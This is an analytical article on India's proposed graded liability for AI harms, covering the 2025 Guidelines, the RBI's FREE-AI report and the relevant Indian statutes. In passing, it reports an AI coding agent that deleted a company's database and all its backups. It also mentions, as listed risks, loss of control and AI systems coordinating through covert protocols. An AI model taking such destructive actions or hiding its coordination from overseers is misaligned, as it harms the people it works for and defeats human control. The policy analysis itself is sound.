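# Graded liability for AI in India's AI Governance Guidelines

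## How India came to propose graded liability, 2023 to October 2025

Graded liability is a proposal for deciding who is responsible for harm that an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes in India. The responsibility of each party that builds, supplies or uses the system would depend on its function, the level of risk and the precautions it took. India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) published the proposal on 5 November 2025 in its *India AI Governance Guidelines* ("the Guidelines"), which do not bind companies, courts or regulators.

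### Who pays when several parties contribute to a harm

Civil liability is the duty to compensate a person one has wronged, and the victim brings the claim. A criminal penalty is the state's punishment for an offence, such as a fine or a prison term, and does not by itself repair the victim's loss. A regulatory duty is an obligation that a public agency enforces, such as keeping audit records, and the agency can act on a breach even if nobody was harmed. A bank whose lending software leaks customers' data may owe those customers compensation and also face an order from its regulator. Indian policy documents often use "liability" for both compensation and regulatory enforcement, so readers can easily mistake a regulator's promise of leniency for a limit on what victims can recover.

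Under fault-based civil liability, usually negligence, the claimant must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the defendant pays even if it was careful. Which rule suits AI is unsettled in India and elsewhere. ACT, a trade association of technology firms, says the answer in American law depends on whether courts treat AI as a product, which points to strict liability, or as a service, which points to negligence. Graded liability is closer to a fault-based rule, because a party's precautions would reduce its responsibility.

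Neither rule settles who the defendant should be. *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, by the software industry group BSA, describes an ordinary case in which one company develops a model, a second builds it into an application, and a third uses the application to summarise documents containing financial data. If a summary is wrong and a client loses money, the fault may lie in the model, in how the second company adapted it, or in the third company's failure to check the result. Mozilla (2025), introducing research it commissioned from the legal scholar Beatriz Botero Arcila, calls this the "problem of many hands". The systems' opacity makes the problem worse. *Reforming India's AI Liability Regime* (2026), by Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas, says that claimants in India struggle to prove causation and obtain evidence, which leaves some harms without a remedy.

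The liability rule also determines who bears the loss when one contributor cannot pay. Suppose the wrong summary costs the client ₹10 lakh (one million rupees), and a court attributes 60% of the fault to a model developer with no assets in India. If each company owes only its own share, the client cannot recover ₹6 lakh. If the client may claim the whole sum from any of them, the company that used the application may have to pay it all and then pursue the developer for its share. In March 2024 the NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, raised the related question in *Liability Rules and Standards* of whether some actors should bear a larger share because they are better able to identify and reduce the risks.

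India's existing internet law, the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act), defines an intermediary, such as a telecom company or search engine, as a party that receives, stores or transmits electronic records for someone else, or provides a service relating to those records. Section 79 of the Act gives intermediaries a safe harbour, which is a conditional immunity from liability for other people's content. Chambers' *Investing in AI in India Part 3* explains that they have this immunity because they are passive transmitters.

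### From a permission rule to a draft report

In 2023 the government was still considering a new statute. MeitY proposed a Digital India Act and outlined it at meetings with interested parties. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) lists the testing of high-risk AI systems and "algorithmic accountability" among the Act's subjects, and notes that MeitY had not circulated a draft.

The government also set up a high-level advisory group that year under its Principal Scientific Adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood. According to IndiaAI, the government's AI portal, the group was to develop an "AI for India-Specific Regulatory Framework". The detailed work went to a subcommittee formed on 9 November 2023 and headed by Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras. Its members included Debjani Ghosh of NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank,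 and Sharad Sharma, co-founder of the technology think tank iSPIRT.

While the subcommittee was at work, MeitY tried a much stricter approach. On 1 March 2024 it issued an advisory telling intermediaries and platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-testing" or "unreliable" AI models to users in India, and to label the output of such models as possibly unreliable. The advisory followed a public quarrel over an answer that Google's Gemini chatbot had given about Prime Minister Narendra Modi. Start-up founders and investors objected that a permission rule would stall them, and lawyers doubted that an advisory under the IT Act could create what amounted to a licensing scheme. The responsible junior minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, replied that the advisory was aimed at large platforms, not start-ups. On 15 March MeitY replaced it with one that dropped the permission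 requirement but kept the labelling. The Guidelines later advised regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licensing conditions "unless deemed necessary".

After that, the government relied on existing law. In a written answer to the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of Parliament, it said in December 2024 that the IT Rules of 2021 already placed duties on intermediaries, including the prompt removal of deepfakes (realistic fabricated images, audio or video). Intermediaries that failed to meet these duties would lose the safe harbour.

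The subcommittee published its draft, the *Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development*, for consultation in early January 2025. According to Mondaq's *Report on AI Governance Guidelines*, the subcommittee distinguished five groups of actors: the people the data describes, data providers, developers, deployers and end-users. It argued that rules aimed at only one group work poorly, and that looking at all the groups together could clarify how responsibilities and liabilities are divided between them. The draft set no criteria for making that division.

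It offered a technical way to trace them. Borrowing from "consent artefacts", the digital records of permissions to share data in MeitY's Electronic Consent Framework, the subcommittee suggested giving each actor an identity that nobody could alter. Regulators could then follow who had done what to a system and establish "liability chains". Sharma's think tank, iSPIRT, defended the idea in its *FAQs and Facts on Techno-Legal Regulation* and described an "AI Chain" that would track liability through distributed ledgers, which are records shared by many parties. Such a record would help with the evidence problem by letting a claimant see which companies had been involved with the system, but it would not show which of them had been careless or how much each should pay.

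The subcommittee listed civil and criminal provisions that already applied to malicious deepfakes and asked for better enforcement of them. But according to Mondaq's summary, it also found that the law lacked means of detecting and preventing deepfakes, and that responsibility was hard to assign because nobody could reliably trace data, models and actors through a system's life. Its proposed remedies included an incident database, voluntary commitments by industry and AI provisions in the coming Digital India Act. At first, only public bodies would have to report to the database, and reporting would serve "harm mitigation, not fault finding", a phrase quoted in Hindustan Times' *Government panel suggests AI incident* (2025). The newspaper also reported a remark with larger consequences for companies, that providers and deployers of AI systems cannot claim safe harbour by default, since in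 many situations they select or modify content. The subcommittee made no recommendation on this.

### What the consultation added

The consultation was due to close on 27 January 2025 but ran until 27 February. It drew more than 2,500 submissions from government bodies, universities, think tanks, industry associations, companies and individuals.

Law students at the National Law Institute University (NLIU) in Bhopal observed in the Cell for Law and Technology, NLIU Bhopal's *Submission of Comments from Public on the Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (2025) that the draft called for mechanisms to clarify accountability without settling whether India meant to govern two parties or three. They wanted to include the integrator, the company between the developer and the deployer, but conceded that no fixed list of duties would suit every integrator. They also asked whether the product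 liability chapter of the Consumer Protection Act, 2019 could cover developers and distributors of AI systems. This may be the most practical question in the consultation for a person injured by a faulty system, because it concerns a claim for compensation under an existing statute.

The Internet Governance Project, a research group on internet policy, argued in *India's Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (2025) that deployers and producers should settle many AI liabilities by contract and that uniform legislation was the wrong tool. Contracts suit companies that can bargain with each other, but they do little for a rejected loan applicant or the target of a deepfake, who has signed nothing with the developer.

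Others doubted that actors would fit neatly into the categories. The Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research organisation, noted that a single actor may fill several roles over a system's life, and Mondaq's *AI Governance Guidelines*, a law-firm commentary, also noted that roles can shift or overlap. A hospital that retrains an open model on its own records and uses it on its own patients is both developer and deployer. Such cases are common, and a scheme that grades responsibility by function has to handle them.

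### The Reserve Bank's case for tolerance

The formula itself was taking shape in banking. In December 2024 the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, announced a committee on the "responsible and ethical enablement" of AI in finance, known as the FREE-AI committee. Pushpak Bhattacharyya of IIT Bombay chaired it. The Reserve Bank of India's *FREE-AI Committee Report* (2025), published on 13 August, set out seven principles, or sutras:

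- Trust is the Foundation
- People First
- Innovation over Restraint
- Fairness and Equity
- Accountability
- Understandable by Design
- Safety, Resilience and Sustainability

The Guidelines adopted all seven of the RBI's principles and adapted them for every sector. The change to the fifth, on accountability, bears directly on liability. The RBI version holds the entities that deploy AI accountable, however autonomous the system, and does not let them pass accountability to the model. That suited a regulator that supervises banks and lenders and has little authority over the companies that train models. The Guidelines cover developers as well as deployers, and tie accountability to function, risk and due diligence.

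Twelve weeks before the Guidelines appeared, Recommendation 8 of the FREE-AI report called for a "graded liability framework". The report argued that legal liability is usually binary, in that a party is liable if it caused the harm and not otherwise. AI systems are probabilistic, so the same system can behave well thousands of times and then fail in a way that its operator did not foresee. If regulators punished every such failure, the report argued, developers would restrict their systems until they were of little use. It concluded that supervisors should tolerate a first or one-off error.

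Under the committee's conditions, an institution must already have had safeguards in place, including incident reporting, root cause analysis, independent audits and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), and must then correct the fault. It would lose this tolerance and could face full supervisory action, including penalties, if it committed repeated breaches, was grossly negligent or failed to fix known problems.

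The tolerance applied to how the regulator treated banks, not to what banks owed their customers. The committee called customer protection "non-negotiable" and held that a bank must still compensate customers for any loss. If a bank's credit software wrongly charged a thousand borrowers, the bank would repay all of them, and the RBI might give it time to repair the software before considering a penalty. This division answers the most obvious objection to the argument, because a system's unpredictability is a reason not to infer carelessness from one failure, but it doesn't justify leaving the loss with the person who suffered it. The passage of the Guidelines that cites the RBI's tolerant stance does not repeat the rule on compensation.

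The committee's survey suggests that few institutions would have qualified for leniency in 2025 if supervisors had applied its conditions strictly. Of the 127 that reported using AI, 18% kept audit logs, 14% carried out regular audits and 14% monitored their systems' performance in real time. The promise of leniency may give the rest a reason to improve.

### The Committee of July 2025

MeitY had by then set up the drafting committee that wrote the Guidelines ("the Committee"). It did so in July 2025, a month before the FREE-AI report came out, and again chose Ravindran as chair. The other members were:

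| Member | Affiliation |
|---|---|
| Abhishek Singh | MeitY |
| Debjani Ghosh | NITI Aayog |
| Kalika Bali | IndiaAI |
| Rahul Matthan | Trilegal, a law firm |
| Amlan Mohanty | NITI Aayog |
| Sharad Sharma | iSPIRT |
| Kavita Bhatia | MeitY and IndiaAI |
| Abhishek Aggarwal | MeitY |
| Avinash Agarwal | Department of Telecommunications |
| Shreeppriya Gopalakrishnan | IndiaAI |

Ravindran, Ghosh, Singh and Matthan had also sat on the FREE-AI committee, which largely explains how a banking regulator's principles became national ones. Nobody on the list came from a consumer organisation.

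The Committee was to review public comments and recommend a framework that promotes innovation and adoption while reducing risks to individuals and society. It was also to provide a rationale based on local factors, a foundation of trust for the long-term growth of India's digital ecosystem, practical guidelines to help Indian firms compete, and principles for sectoral regulators, which each supervise one industry. Its terms of reference did not mention compensation for people harmed by AI.

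A news report carried by LexisNexis (2025) called the result "a significantly changed revision" of the January draft, which is a fair description of the changes on liability. The subcommittee had hoped to clarify how liability is divided among the actors, whereas the Committee named criteria for dividing it. The Guidelines replaced the liability chains with more conventional instruments such as transparency reports, audits and grievance procedures, and their techno-legal part dealt instead with privacy in model training and marking AI-generated content. The January remark on safe harbour became a recommendation to amend the IT Act to state how the law classifies AI systems and how liability applies to them. The Committee listed developers, deployers and users as actors, but not the students' integrator.

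## What the November 2025 text says about liability

The Committee set out graded liability in less than a page of section 2.5, the accountability section of MeitY's Guidelines. It favours a system in which each party's responsibility depends on the function it performed, the level of risk anticipated and how far it exercised due diligence. It did not explain these factors further, so readers have to work out their meaning from the rest of the document.

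### The three factors applied to a wrong diagnosis

Khaitan & Co (2025), an Indian law firm, observed that when an AI system gets a diagnosis wrong, the developer, the hospital that procured the system or the physician could be liable. In the Committee's terms, the hospital is a deployer and the physician is a user.

Function means the part each of them played. The developer trained and tested the system, the hospital decided which patients it would screen and who would check the results, and the physician acted on the output. The Committee calls the functions in the AI value chain "dynamic" and gives training, customisation and distribution as examples. Function is therefore a better basis for responsibility than a fixed label, because a hospital that retrains the model can be responsible for a developer's function as well as its own.

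The second factor, risk, would presumably count heavily against the hospital, because the Committee names health and finance as sensitive sectors where high-risk uses may need extra safeguards. It is harder to apply to a developer whose general-purpose model the hospital adapted, since that developer may have had customer service in mind. The result depends largely on the word "anticipated", and the Committee does not say who must anticipate the risk. If the test is what the developer actually foresaw, a company that never looked for dangers would bear less liability than one that did. A company could not reduce its liability this way under the test generally used in negligence law, which is what a careful developer would have foreseen.

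Due diligence for the developer could mean red teaming and checking that the system works on Indian patients. For the hospital, it could mean a trial on its own patients, records of the system's errors and a rule that a physician review each result. The physician might only have to look at the scan before accepting the output. These are inferences, and the text gives very little support for those about users. The practical guidance in Part 4 addresses people who develop or deploy AI systems, and the passage on legal enforcement also names only developers and deployers. "User" covers a physician, a bank clerk and a person who makes deepfakes, and the same standard of care could hardly suit all of them.

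### One formula in three wordings

The formula appears in the accountability principle in Part 1, in the executive summary and in section 2.5, and the wording changes each time.

| | Accountability principle | Executive summary | Section 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the factors determine | Accountability | Liability | Liability, described as "responsibility" |
| Risk | "risk of harm" | "level of risk" | "level of risk anticipated" |
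| Due diligence | "due diligence conditions imposed" | "whether due diligence was observed" | "the degree to which due diligence is undertaken" |

The differences matter most for due diligence. Suppose the hospital tested the system and kept records but skipped an audit. Under the executive summary's yes-or-no wording, it did not observe due diligence and may get no credit for the testing and records. Section 2.5 treats due diligence as a matter of degree, so they would count for something. The principle refers to conditions that have been "imposed", which suggests that the standard is whatever a law or regulator required in advance. If no regulator has imposed any conditions, that wording gives a court no standard to apply.

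Section 2.5 also seems to contain a slip, because responsibility "proportional" to due diligence would literally rise with the care a party took. The Committee must have meant the reverse, since it wanted to leave room for responsible innovation and cited the RBI's leniency towards careful banks. The Guidelines are not binding, so no court has to choose between the three versions, but a ministry that turned the formula into a rule would have to.

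Commentators have read the proposal in incompatible ways. According to JSA's *India Artificial Intelligence Governance Guidelines* (2025), a law-firm note, the framework requires organisations to adopt a graded liability system. But the framework only recommends such a system, and a company cannot set the rules for its own liability to third parties. The misreading may come from the executive summary, where the sentence on graded liability begins with "Adopt" and does not say who should adopt it. Sinha (2025), in *India's New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing*, took the proposal to be a graded system of penalties. Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Consumer Rights in India Working Paper*, suggested that product liability could be seen as its legal form. Product liability lets consumers claim compensation for defective products and services, which is different from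 a scale of penalties.

### Recommendations about duties

The Committee followed the formula with three recommendations:

1. Clarify how existing rules, such as the IT Act, govern developers, deployers and end-users.
2. Recommend principles for attributing liability and responsibility in proportion to each party's function and the risk of harm.
3. Develop accountability frameworks to mitigate harm.

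Only the second deals directly with who should be liable, and the Committee illustrated it with transparency reporting, audits and grievance redressal. These are regulatory duties for an organisation to perform, not rules on compensation. If a developer publishes a report on its diagnostic system, a patient whose cancer the system missed still does not know whom to sue or for how much. The examples make graded liability look more like a scale of compliance obligations than a way of sharing out losses.

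The second recommendation drops due diligence and mentions only function and risk. This may be an oversight, but it makes sense if the Committee was thinking about duties. A regulator can decide in advance, based on what a hospital does and how dangerous an error would be, that the hospital must audit its diagnostic system. It can only find out later whether the hospital did so. On this reading, function and risk determine a party's duties, and due diligence determines whether the party has met them. This scheme is workable for a regulator, though the Committee never states it explicitly.

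The list of recommendations that closes section 2.5 is firmer than the body of the section, replacing "recommend principles" with "impose obligations". The list also drops audits from the examples and adds content removal and "legal assistance". The IT Rules already require online platforms to remove content, a duty that has little to do with a wrong diagnosis. The Committee does not say whether legal assistance means helping the police or helping claimants. Similarly, the body says that organisations "should establish" grievance channels, while the list recommends that the government "mandate" them.

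The Committee most likely had a sequence in mind. It wrote that its accountability mechanisms should promote voluntary compliance "as a first step", and that binding enforcement might become necessary afterwards. But it did not tie the word "impose" in its list to any later stage, so a company reading section 2.5 cannot tell whether the Committee wanted an obligation now or only a principle. As Mondaq notes, the Guidelines create no new penalties or offences.

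In its February 2026 summary of MeitY's Guidelines, the government referred to "graded obligations and liability", a phrase that at least separates obligations from liability. It also acknowledged "insufficient clarity" about how to attribute liability among developers, deployers and end-users.

### Tolerance for a first error

The Committee accepted that AI systems are probabilistic and may cause harm "despite reasonable precautions". It noted that the RBI's FREE-AI committee had called for a "tolerant" stance in finance towards first-time or one-off errors, but did not itself recommend this stance for other sectors. It said each sectoral regulator could choose its own enforcement strategy, but that "rule of law is paramount" and enforcement should focus on preventing harm while leaving space for responsible innovation.

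This passage is cautious and gives regulators little help with a hard case. The Committee did not repeat the conditions for leniency that the Reserve Bank of India (2025) had published, or the rule on compensating customers. If a health regulator wanted to be lenient towards a hospital over its first misdiagnosis, the Guidelines contain no test for whether the hospital deserves it. They also don't assure the injured patient that leniency towards the hospital leaves a claim for compensation intact.

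The Committee offered leniency in two other places. It wanted organisations to report incidents to a national database without the threat of penalties. It also proposed regulatory sandboxes, controlled settings for trying out new technology, with "reasonable legal immunities" for firms that publish what they tested, what guardrails they used and what risks they observed. Requiring publication in return for immunity is sensible, because other firms and regulators can learn from the results. However, the Committee did not say whether the immunity would cover only regulatory action or would also block a claim by someone injured by a test.

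### How the Committee hoped to secure compliance

Most of section 2.5 concerns ways of getting firms to behave well without a new law. The Committee listed six mechanisms:

- internal policies, such as updated terms of service
- transparency reports, which may include red-teaming results and impact assessments
- self-certifications, which firms validate through auditors or standards bodies
- monitoring by competitors and civil society
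- hearings before regulators and parliamentary bodies
- techno-legal measures, which build compliance into a system's design

The Committee acknowledged that voluntary frameworks lack legal force and depend on peer pressure, reputation and institutional oversight. It proposed rewards for firms that take part, including access to sandboxes, public certification, technical help and venture capital. A large company that sells to banks may care a good deal about certification, but a small developer of a deepfake app has no comparable reputation to protect and is more likely to cause harm on purpose.

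These mechanisms could supply evidence for the due diligence factor, such as an audit that a hospital could show a court. The Committee did not make that connection or say that a certified firm would owe less. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas recommended that India explicitly explore a safe harbour based on certification. That would give firms a much stronger reason to submit to audits, but it would also make a victim's compensation depend on the quality of the auditor.

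Deployers would also run grievance channels. The Committee wanted these to be visible, multilingual and reasonably quick, and to protect people who complain from retaliation. Companies would analyse the complaints and use them to improve their products. Khaitan & Co were optimistic about the channels because the grievance system India requires social media companies to run has resolved many content disputes without outside help. The comparison is limited because a platform can settle a complaint about a post by removing it, while a patient with a delayed diagnosis needs money or treatment. The Committee did not say that a grievance channel should be able to offer either.

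The guidelines call for transparency about the AI value chain mainly so that regulators can learn how companies design their systems, which parties are involved, how those parties are related, and where the data and computing power come from. Firms could give sensitive reports to regulators in confidence. That protects trade secrets, but claimants may never see the document most useful to them.

The Committee also asked for a master circular, a single document that lists the regulations that apply to AI and gives best practices for complying with them. It would be useful to start-ups that cannot afford much legal advice. A circular can explain existing law but not change it, so it would not by itself create graded liability.

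### Liability in the action plan

The action plan in Part 3 lists "Develop clear liability regimes across the AI value chain" as a short-term item. It does not specify how long the short term is or which body should do the work. None of the six outcomes listed beside the short-term items mentions liability. Amending laws is a medium-term item, so unless Parliament acted early, the short-term work could produce principles or a draft but could not change anyone's rights in court.

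The risk factor has a similar timing problem. The Committee wanted an India-specific system for assessing and classifying risks, with attention to vulnerable groups such as children, and listed it as short-term work. It also wanted the incident database to inform that system. But under the plan, the government would only prepare the groundwork for the database in the short term and start operating it in the medium term. The first classification would therefore have to rely on other evidence, such as foreign incidents or expert judgement.

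The Committee gave a timeframe in months only for the accountability mechanisms. It wrote that MeitY "may publish a schedule" for complying with them "in the next 9-12 months", which would be August to November 2026 if counted from the Guidelines' release. The months could refer to publishing the schedule or to complying with it, and "may" did not commit MeitY to either.

### What the text leaves out

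Sinha called the Guidelines "conspicuously light on accountability and liability questions". The criticism is fair on liability. The Committee's glossary defines 28 terms, including "GPU" and "small language models", but not developer, deployer, user, liability or due diligence. The Committee said elsewhere that the IT Act needed to define the roles of developer, deployer and user. Until it does, it is unclear how the graded liability formula applies to a company that supplies training data or a manufacturer that builds a model into a scanner.

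The Guidelines also set no risk thresholds. The Committee described six categories of risk, from malicious use to threats to national security, and distinguished low-risk from high-risk applications without defining the boundary between them. The developer of a chatbot that answers questions about diet cannot tell from the Guidelines whether the chatbot is a low-risk information service or a high-risk health application.

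The phrase "reasonable precautions" is the closest the text comes to a standard of fault, and it sounds like negligence. But the Committee used it to describe how AI systems can fail, and did not say that a party who took such precautions would escape liability. The product liability reading suggests liability without fault. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas describe manufacturers' liability under the Consumer Protection Act as strict, and if the same rule applied to a developer, its due diligence would not affect what it owed a patient.

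The Committee also did not say who bears the burden of proof, which may decide more cases than the formula would. A patient who must prove that the hospital never tested the system may lose because the hospital holds the records. Placing the burden on the hospital would give it a strong reason to keep good records. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas proposed that India introduce presumptions of causation and rules on disclosing evidence, which would shift some of the burden away from claimants.

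The Guidelines also give no rule for dividing damages. The Committee named three factors but gave them no weights, so two judges could apply the formula correctly and reach different results. Kumar and colleagues describe a 2026 case in which an AI coding agent deleted a company's entire database and all its backups. They ask whether liability should fall on the company behind the AI model, the coding tool that deployed it or the firm that gave the agent access. One judge might give most weight to function and blame the tool's maker, while another might give most weight to due diligence and blame the firm for leaving its backups within the agent's reach. The Guidelines also do not say whether a victim could recover the whole loss from one party if another could not pay.

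Discussing a misdiagnosed cancer, Kumar and colleagues say that perhaps every party should be liable "in varying degrees", and ask what framework would set the proportions. Ravindran, who chaired the Committee, is one of the paper's four authors and was still treating this central question of graded liability as open nine months after the Guidelines came out.

Insurance could protect victims against a defendant who cannot pay, but the Guidelines mention it only as an industry that uses AI and has its own regulator. The Committee did not suggest that developers or deployers should carry insurance.

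A policy document need not be as detailed as a statute, and the Committee left several of these matters to later reviews and amendments. But it could have specified who must compensate the victim, as the RBI's committee did in its recommendations.

### Very large harms

The Committee listed severe risks, including loss of control over AI systems, which it said could disrupt public order and safety, and threats to national security such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also warned that advanced systems might coordinate through covert protocols. Its remedies are preventive: human review at critical decision points, monitoring, audit trails and automatic circuit breakers where events move too fast for people to intervene.

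The Committee proposed only the ordinary formula for liability after such an event, with no strict liability for the most dangerous systems, no compensation fund and no compulsory insurance. The risk factor could justify heavier duties for a company that runs a power grid with AI, but it would not ensure that the company could pay for the damage. If an AI agent caused a blackout that cost ₹5,000 crore (50 billion rupees) and the responsible developer had assets of ₹50 crore, the victims would recover at most 1% of their losses, even if a court held the developer wholly liable.

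The word "anticipated" creates a further difficulty. If responsibility increases with the risk that a developer anticipated, it could be lowest for harms that nobody foresaw. The Committee itself said that AI systems can evolve in ways that are hard to predict, and a loss of control may well take an unforeseen form.

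## Who would be liable under existing law, and the rule changes of 2026

Nobody can sue under the Guidelines, so a person harmed by an AI system in India has to rely on laws that Parliament mostly passed without AI in mind. The Committee thought those laws were enough for now. It wrote in MeitY's Guidelines that, given its current assessment of the risks, India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage".

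### The case for relying on existing law

The Committee's main reason for deferring new AI laws was that many harmful uses of AI are already unlawful. For example, the police can prosecute fraud that uses a cloned voice under a law that doesn't mention voice cloning. The Committee also preferred to have sectoral regulators oversee the uses of AI rather than regulate the technology itself. A banking regulator already has expertise in lending and powers over lenders that a new AI agency would need years to acquire. The Committee wanted wide adoption of AI to raise productivity, and it worried that burdensome rules would hold back a young industry. Voluntary measures could meanwhile produce evidence about which binding rules India needed, and the action plan lists new laws as a long-term item.

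These are good reasons not to rush a statute, but they explain liability less well, because conduct can be unlawful even when the victim has no claim for compensation against anyone who can pay.

The Committee qualified its position in two ways. It saw an "urgent need" for a comprehensive review of the law to find gaps. It cited the statute on prenatal diagnosis, since people could misuse AI models that analyse radiology images to learn the sex of a foetus and then abort girls. It also recommended targeted amendments, notably to copyright law, data protection law and the IT Act's provisions on classification and liability. The IT Act is a large exception, because the Committee itself called it the primary legislation on the liability of digital platforms.

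An annexure matches seven kinds of harm to existing statutes. Three of its rows show how far the approach goes:

| Harm | Statutes the Committee listed |
|---|---|
| Impersonation with a deepfake | Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, 2023 (the penal code); IT Act |
| Use of personal data without consent to train AI models | Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023; IT Act |
| Discrimination by AI recruitment tools | Four statutes: one on disability rights, one on transgender people, one on wages, and one on atrocities against Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes (officially listed disadvantaged communities) |

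The impersonation row lists mostly criminal offences, so it mainly helps the police pursue whoever made the deepfake. The laws in the hiring row protect particular groups, and they do not cover a 55-year-old whom a recruitment tool rejects because of age. The table, which the Committee called illustrative, names no defendants or remedies. None of its seven rows covers bodily injury, so it omits wrong diagnosis, the standard example in this debate.

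### What a victim can claim

The IT Act contains both offences and a right to compensation. Section 66D punishes people who cheat by impersonating someone through a computer, such as a scammer who uses a deepfake of a company director. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas explain that section 43A makes a company pay compensation if it is negligent in protecting sensitive personal data and someone suffers a wrongful loss. A hospital could owe compensation under section 43A for leaving patients' scans on an open server, but not for using software that misreads a scan, because a misreading is not a failure of data security.

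The Digital Personal Data Protection Act (DPDP Act) applies to "data fiduciaries", the parties that decide why and how to process personal data. They must obtain informed consent, keep the data secure and report breaches. According to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in India*, a law-firm guide, fiduciaries that the government classes as "significant" must also carry out algorithmic audits. A developer that trains a model on patients' records could be a data fiduciary, and so could the hospital that supplied them.

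The government notified the DPDP Act's rules in November 2025, shortly after the Guidelines came out, and began to bring the Act into force in stages. The provisions that set up the Data Protection Board took effect at once, but on the timetable published then, the main duties on consent and security start only in May 2027. The Board can impose penalties of up to ₹250 crore (2.5 billion rupees), which go to the state and not to the person whose data a company misused. The Act will also repeal section 43A of the IT Act when the main duties start, so victims of a data leak will lose their statutory right to compensation, although they will have a stronger regulator.

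The Consumer Protection Act, 2019 is more promising for a person with a physical injury. The Committee's summary of the Act covers unfair trade practices, misleading advertisements, deficient services, and the consumer authority's power to order corrective advertising or impose penalties. It leaves out Chapter VI, on product liability, which deals directly with compensation.

Under the Consumer Protection Act, 2019, a consumer can complain to a consumer commission about a deficient service, and deficiency includes negligence that causes loss or injury. The Act's definitions exclude free services and people who buy for a commercial purpose (LawX.in, *Section 2 of The Consumer Protection Act, 2019*, 2019). Someone who follows a free chatbot's medical advice may therefore have no claim as a consumer, and a company whose AI coding agent deletes its database probably has none either.

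Chapter VI, whose text is on India Code, the government's online collection of statutes, lets a consumer claim compensation from three kinds of business:

- A manufacturer is liable if the product has a manufacturing defect, a defective design or inadequate warnings, or does not match its specifications or express warranty.
- A service provider is liable if its service was faulty or deficient, if its negligence caused harm, or if it gave inadequate warnings.
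- A seller that did not make the product is liable in narrower circumstances, for example if it altered the product and the alteration was a substantial factor in the harm.

A seller can also be liable if the manufacturer is unknown or beyond the reach of Indian law. An Indian distributor might therefore have to pay for a defect in a foreign developer's AI product.

The law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas treats the manufacturer's liability as strict and the service provider's as generally fault-based. The subsection on negligence is narrower, since it only stops a manufacturer from using its lack of negligence in making an express warranty as a defence. But none of the listed defects requires proof of negligence, so the strict reading is reasonable.

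Whether AI is a "product" at all is harder to settle. The Act defines a product as an article, goods, substance or raw material in a "gaseous, liquid, or solid state", which fits a scanner better than software that runs on a remote server. In a case brought by Tata Consultancy Services, the Supreme Court held that software counts as "goods", but it did so under a state sales tax law, and Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas regard the precedent as only persuasive here.

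They also doubt that the definition of "defect" suits AI, because it depends on a standard required by law or contract. Their example is an AI baby monitor that mistakes a reporter's voice on television for a command and keeps nudging the baby into another room. If no law or contract required the manufacturer to prevent this, the fault may not be a defect. However, the full definition reproduced by LawX.in also includes any standard "claimed by the trader in any manner whatsoever". If the manufacturer advertised that the monitor ignores background noise, the parents could rely on that claim. A commission may likewise hold companies to the accuracy they advertise for their systems.

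Chapter VI covers personal injury, damage to other property and related distress, but not commercial or economic loss. Even if software counts as a product, a client who loses money because an AI-generated summary was wrong could not claim under the chapter.

Negligence avoids several of these limits. The claimant does not have to be a consumer or have a contract with the defendant, and can in principle sue anyone in the AI value chain for damages. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused actual harm. Causation is usually the hardest part to prove with AI. Courts ask whether the harm would have happened without the breach, which is difficult to answer when an output may depend on training data, a later update and the user's input. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas points out that the Consumer Protection Act does not require developers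 or deployers to keep detailed operating records, so the evidence may not exist.

Patients are in a better position than most claimants. In *Savita Garg v. National Heart Institute* (2004), a hospital failed to produce a dead patient's records, and the Supreme Court made it prove that it had taken due care. In *Spring Meadows Hospital v. Harjol Ahluwalia* (1998), an unqualified nurse's injection left a child in a vegetative state. The Court found both the nurse and a doctor negligent but placed liability on the hospital. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas warn that the same approach to AI would punish the most visible party rather than the one at fault. That is a fair worry about a deployer with no control over the system, but a hospital, unlike a patient, chooses its software and can demand test results from the vendor.

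In some fields, the law already specifies who must pay. The Securities and Exchange Board of India made stock exchanges and other firms it regulates solely responsible for the outputs of the AI tools they use. The Motor Vehicles Act, 1988 provides compensation for accident victims without proof of fault. Both rules are simpler than graded liability and give the victim an obvious defendant. But the securities rule puts pressure on developers only if the regulated firms can recover their losses by contract.

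### Safe harbour for systems that write their own content

Section 79 of the IT Act provides a defence for intermediaries and does not give anyone a right to compensation. An intermediary can use the defence only if it does not initiate the transmission, select the recipient, or select or modify the information. It must also observe due diligence and remove unlawful content after a court order or government notice. Even if a company loses the defence, a claimant must still prove defamation, negligence or some other wrong to hold it liable.

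A messaging service that carries a user's photograph easily meets these conditions. A chatbot's user starts the exchange and receives the answer, but the chatbot composes the words. An image editor modifies the photograph by design. The Committee concluded that the immunity does not appear to cover many systems that generate or modify content. A developer could argue that the output is only a mechanical response to the user's prompt and so is the user's content. That argument is plausible for a tool that translates a letter, but much less so for a chatbot that makes up a criminal record for a real person.

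MeitY tightened the due diligence rules before anyone had settled this question. It notified amendments to the IT Rules on 10 February 2026 and brought them into force ten days later, which Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas' *Summary Note* (2026) called an "aggressive timeline". On 26 February, the Gazette of India's *Corrigenda* (2026) corrected a reference that had cited the code of criminal procedure without the penal code, an error that may have resulted from haste.

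The amendments concern "synthetically generated information", which CMS describes as audio or visual content created or altered by computer that looks real and is likely to be mistaken for a real person or event. Routine editing in good faith is exempt. The definition excludes text, so the labelling rules do not cover a false paragraph that a chatbot writes about someone. Bar and Bench (2026), a legal news site, reported that the amendments also extend existing takedown duties to synthetic content.

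An intermediary whose service lets people create or share synthetic content must use reasonable technical measures to block unlawful material, including non-consensual sexual images and deceptive depictions of real people. It must label other synthetic content and embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier. Before publishing a post, the largest social media platforms must also ask the user whether it is synthetic, check the answer and label the post if it is. SCC Online (2026) noted that intermediaries must now send users a notice in clear and simple language at least once every three months.

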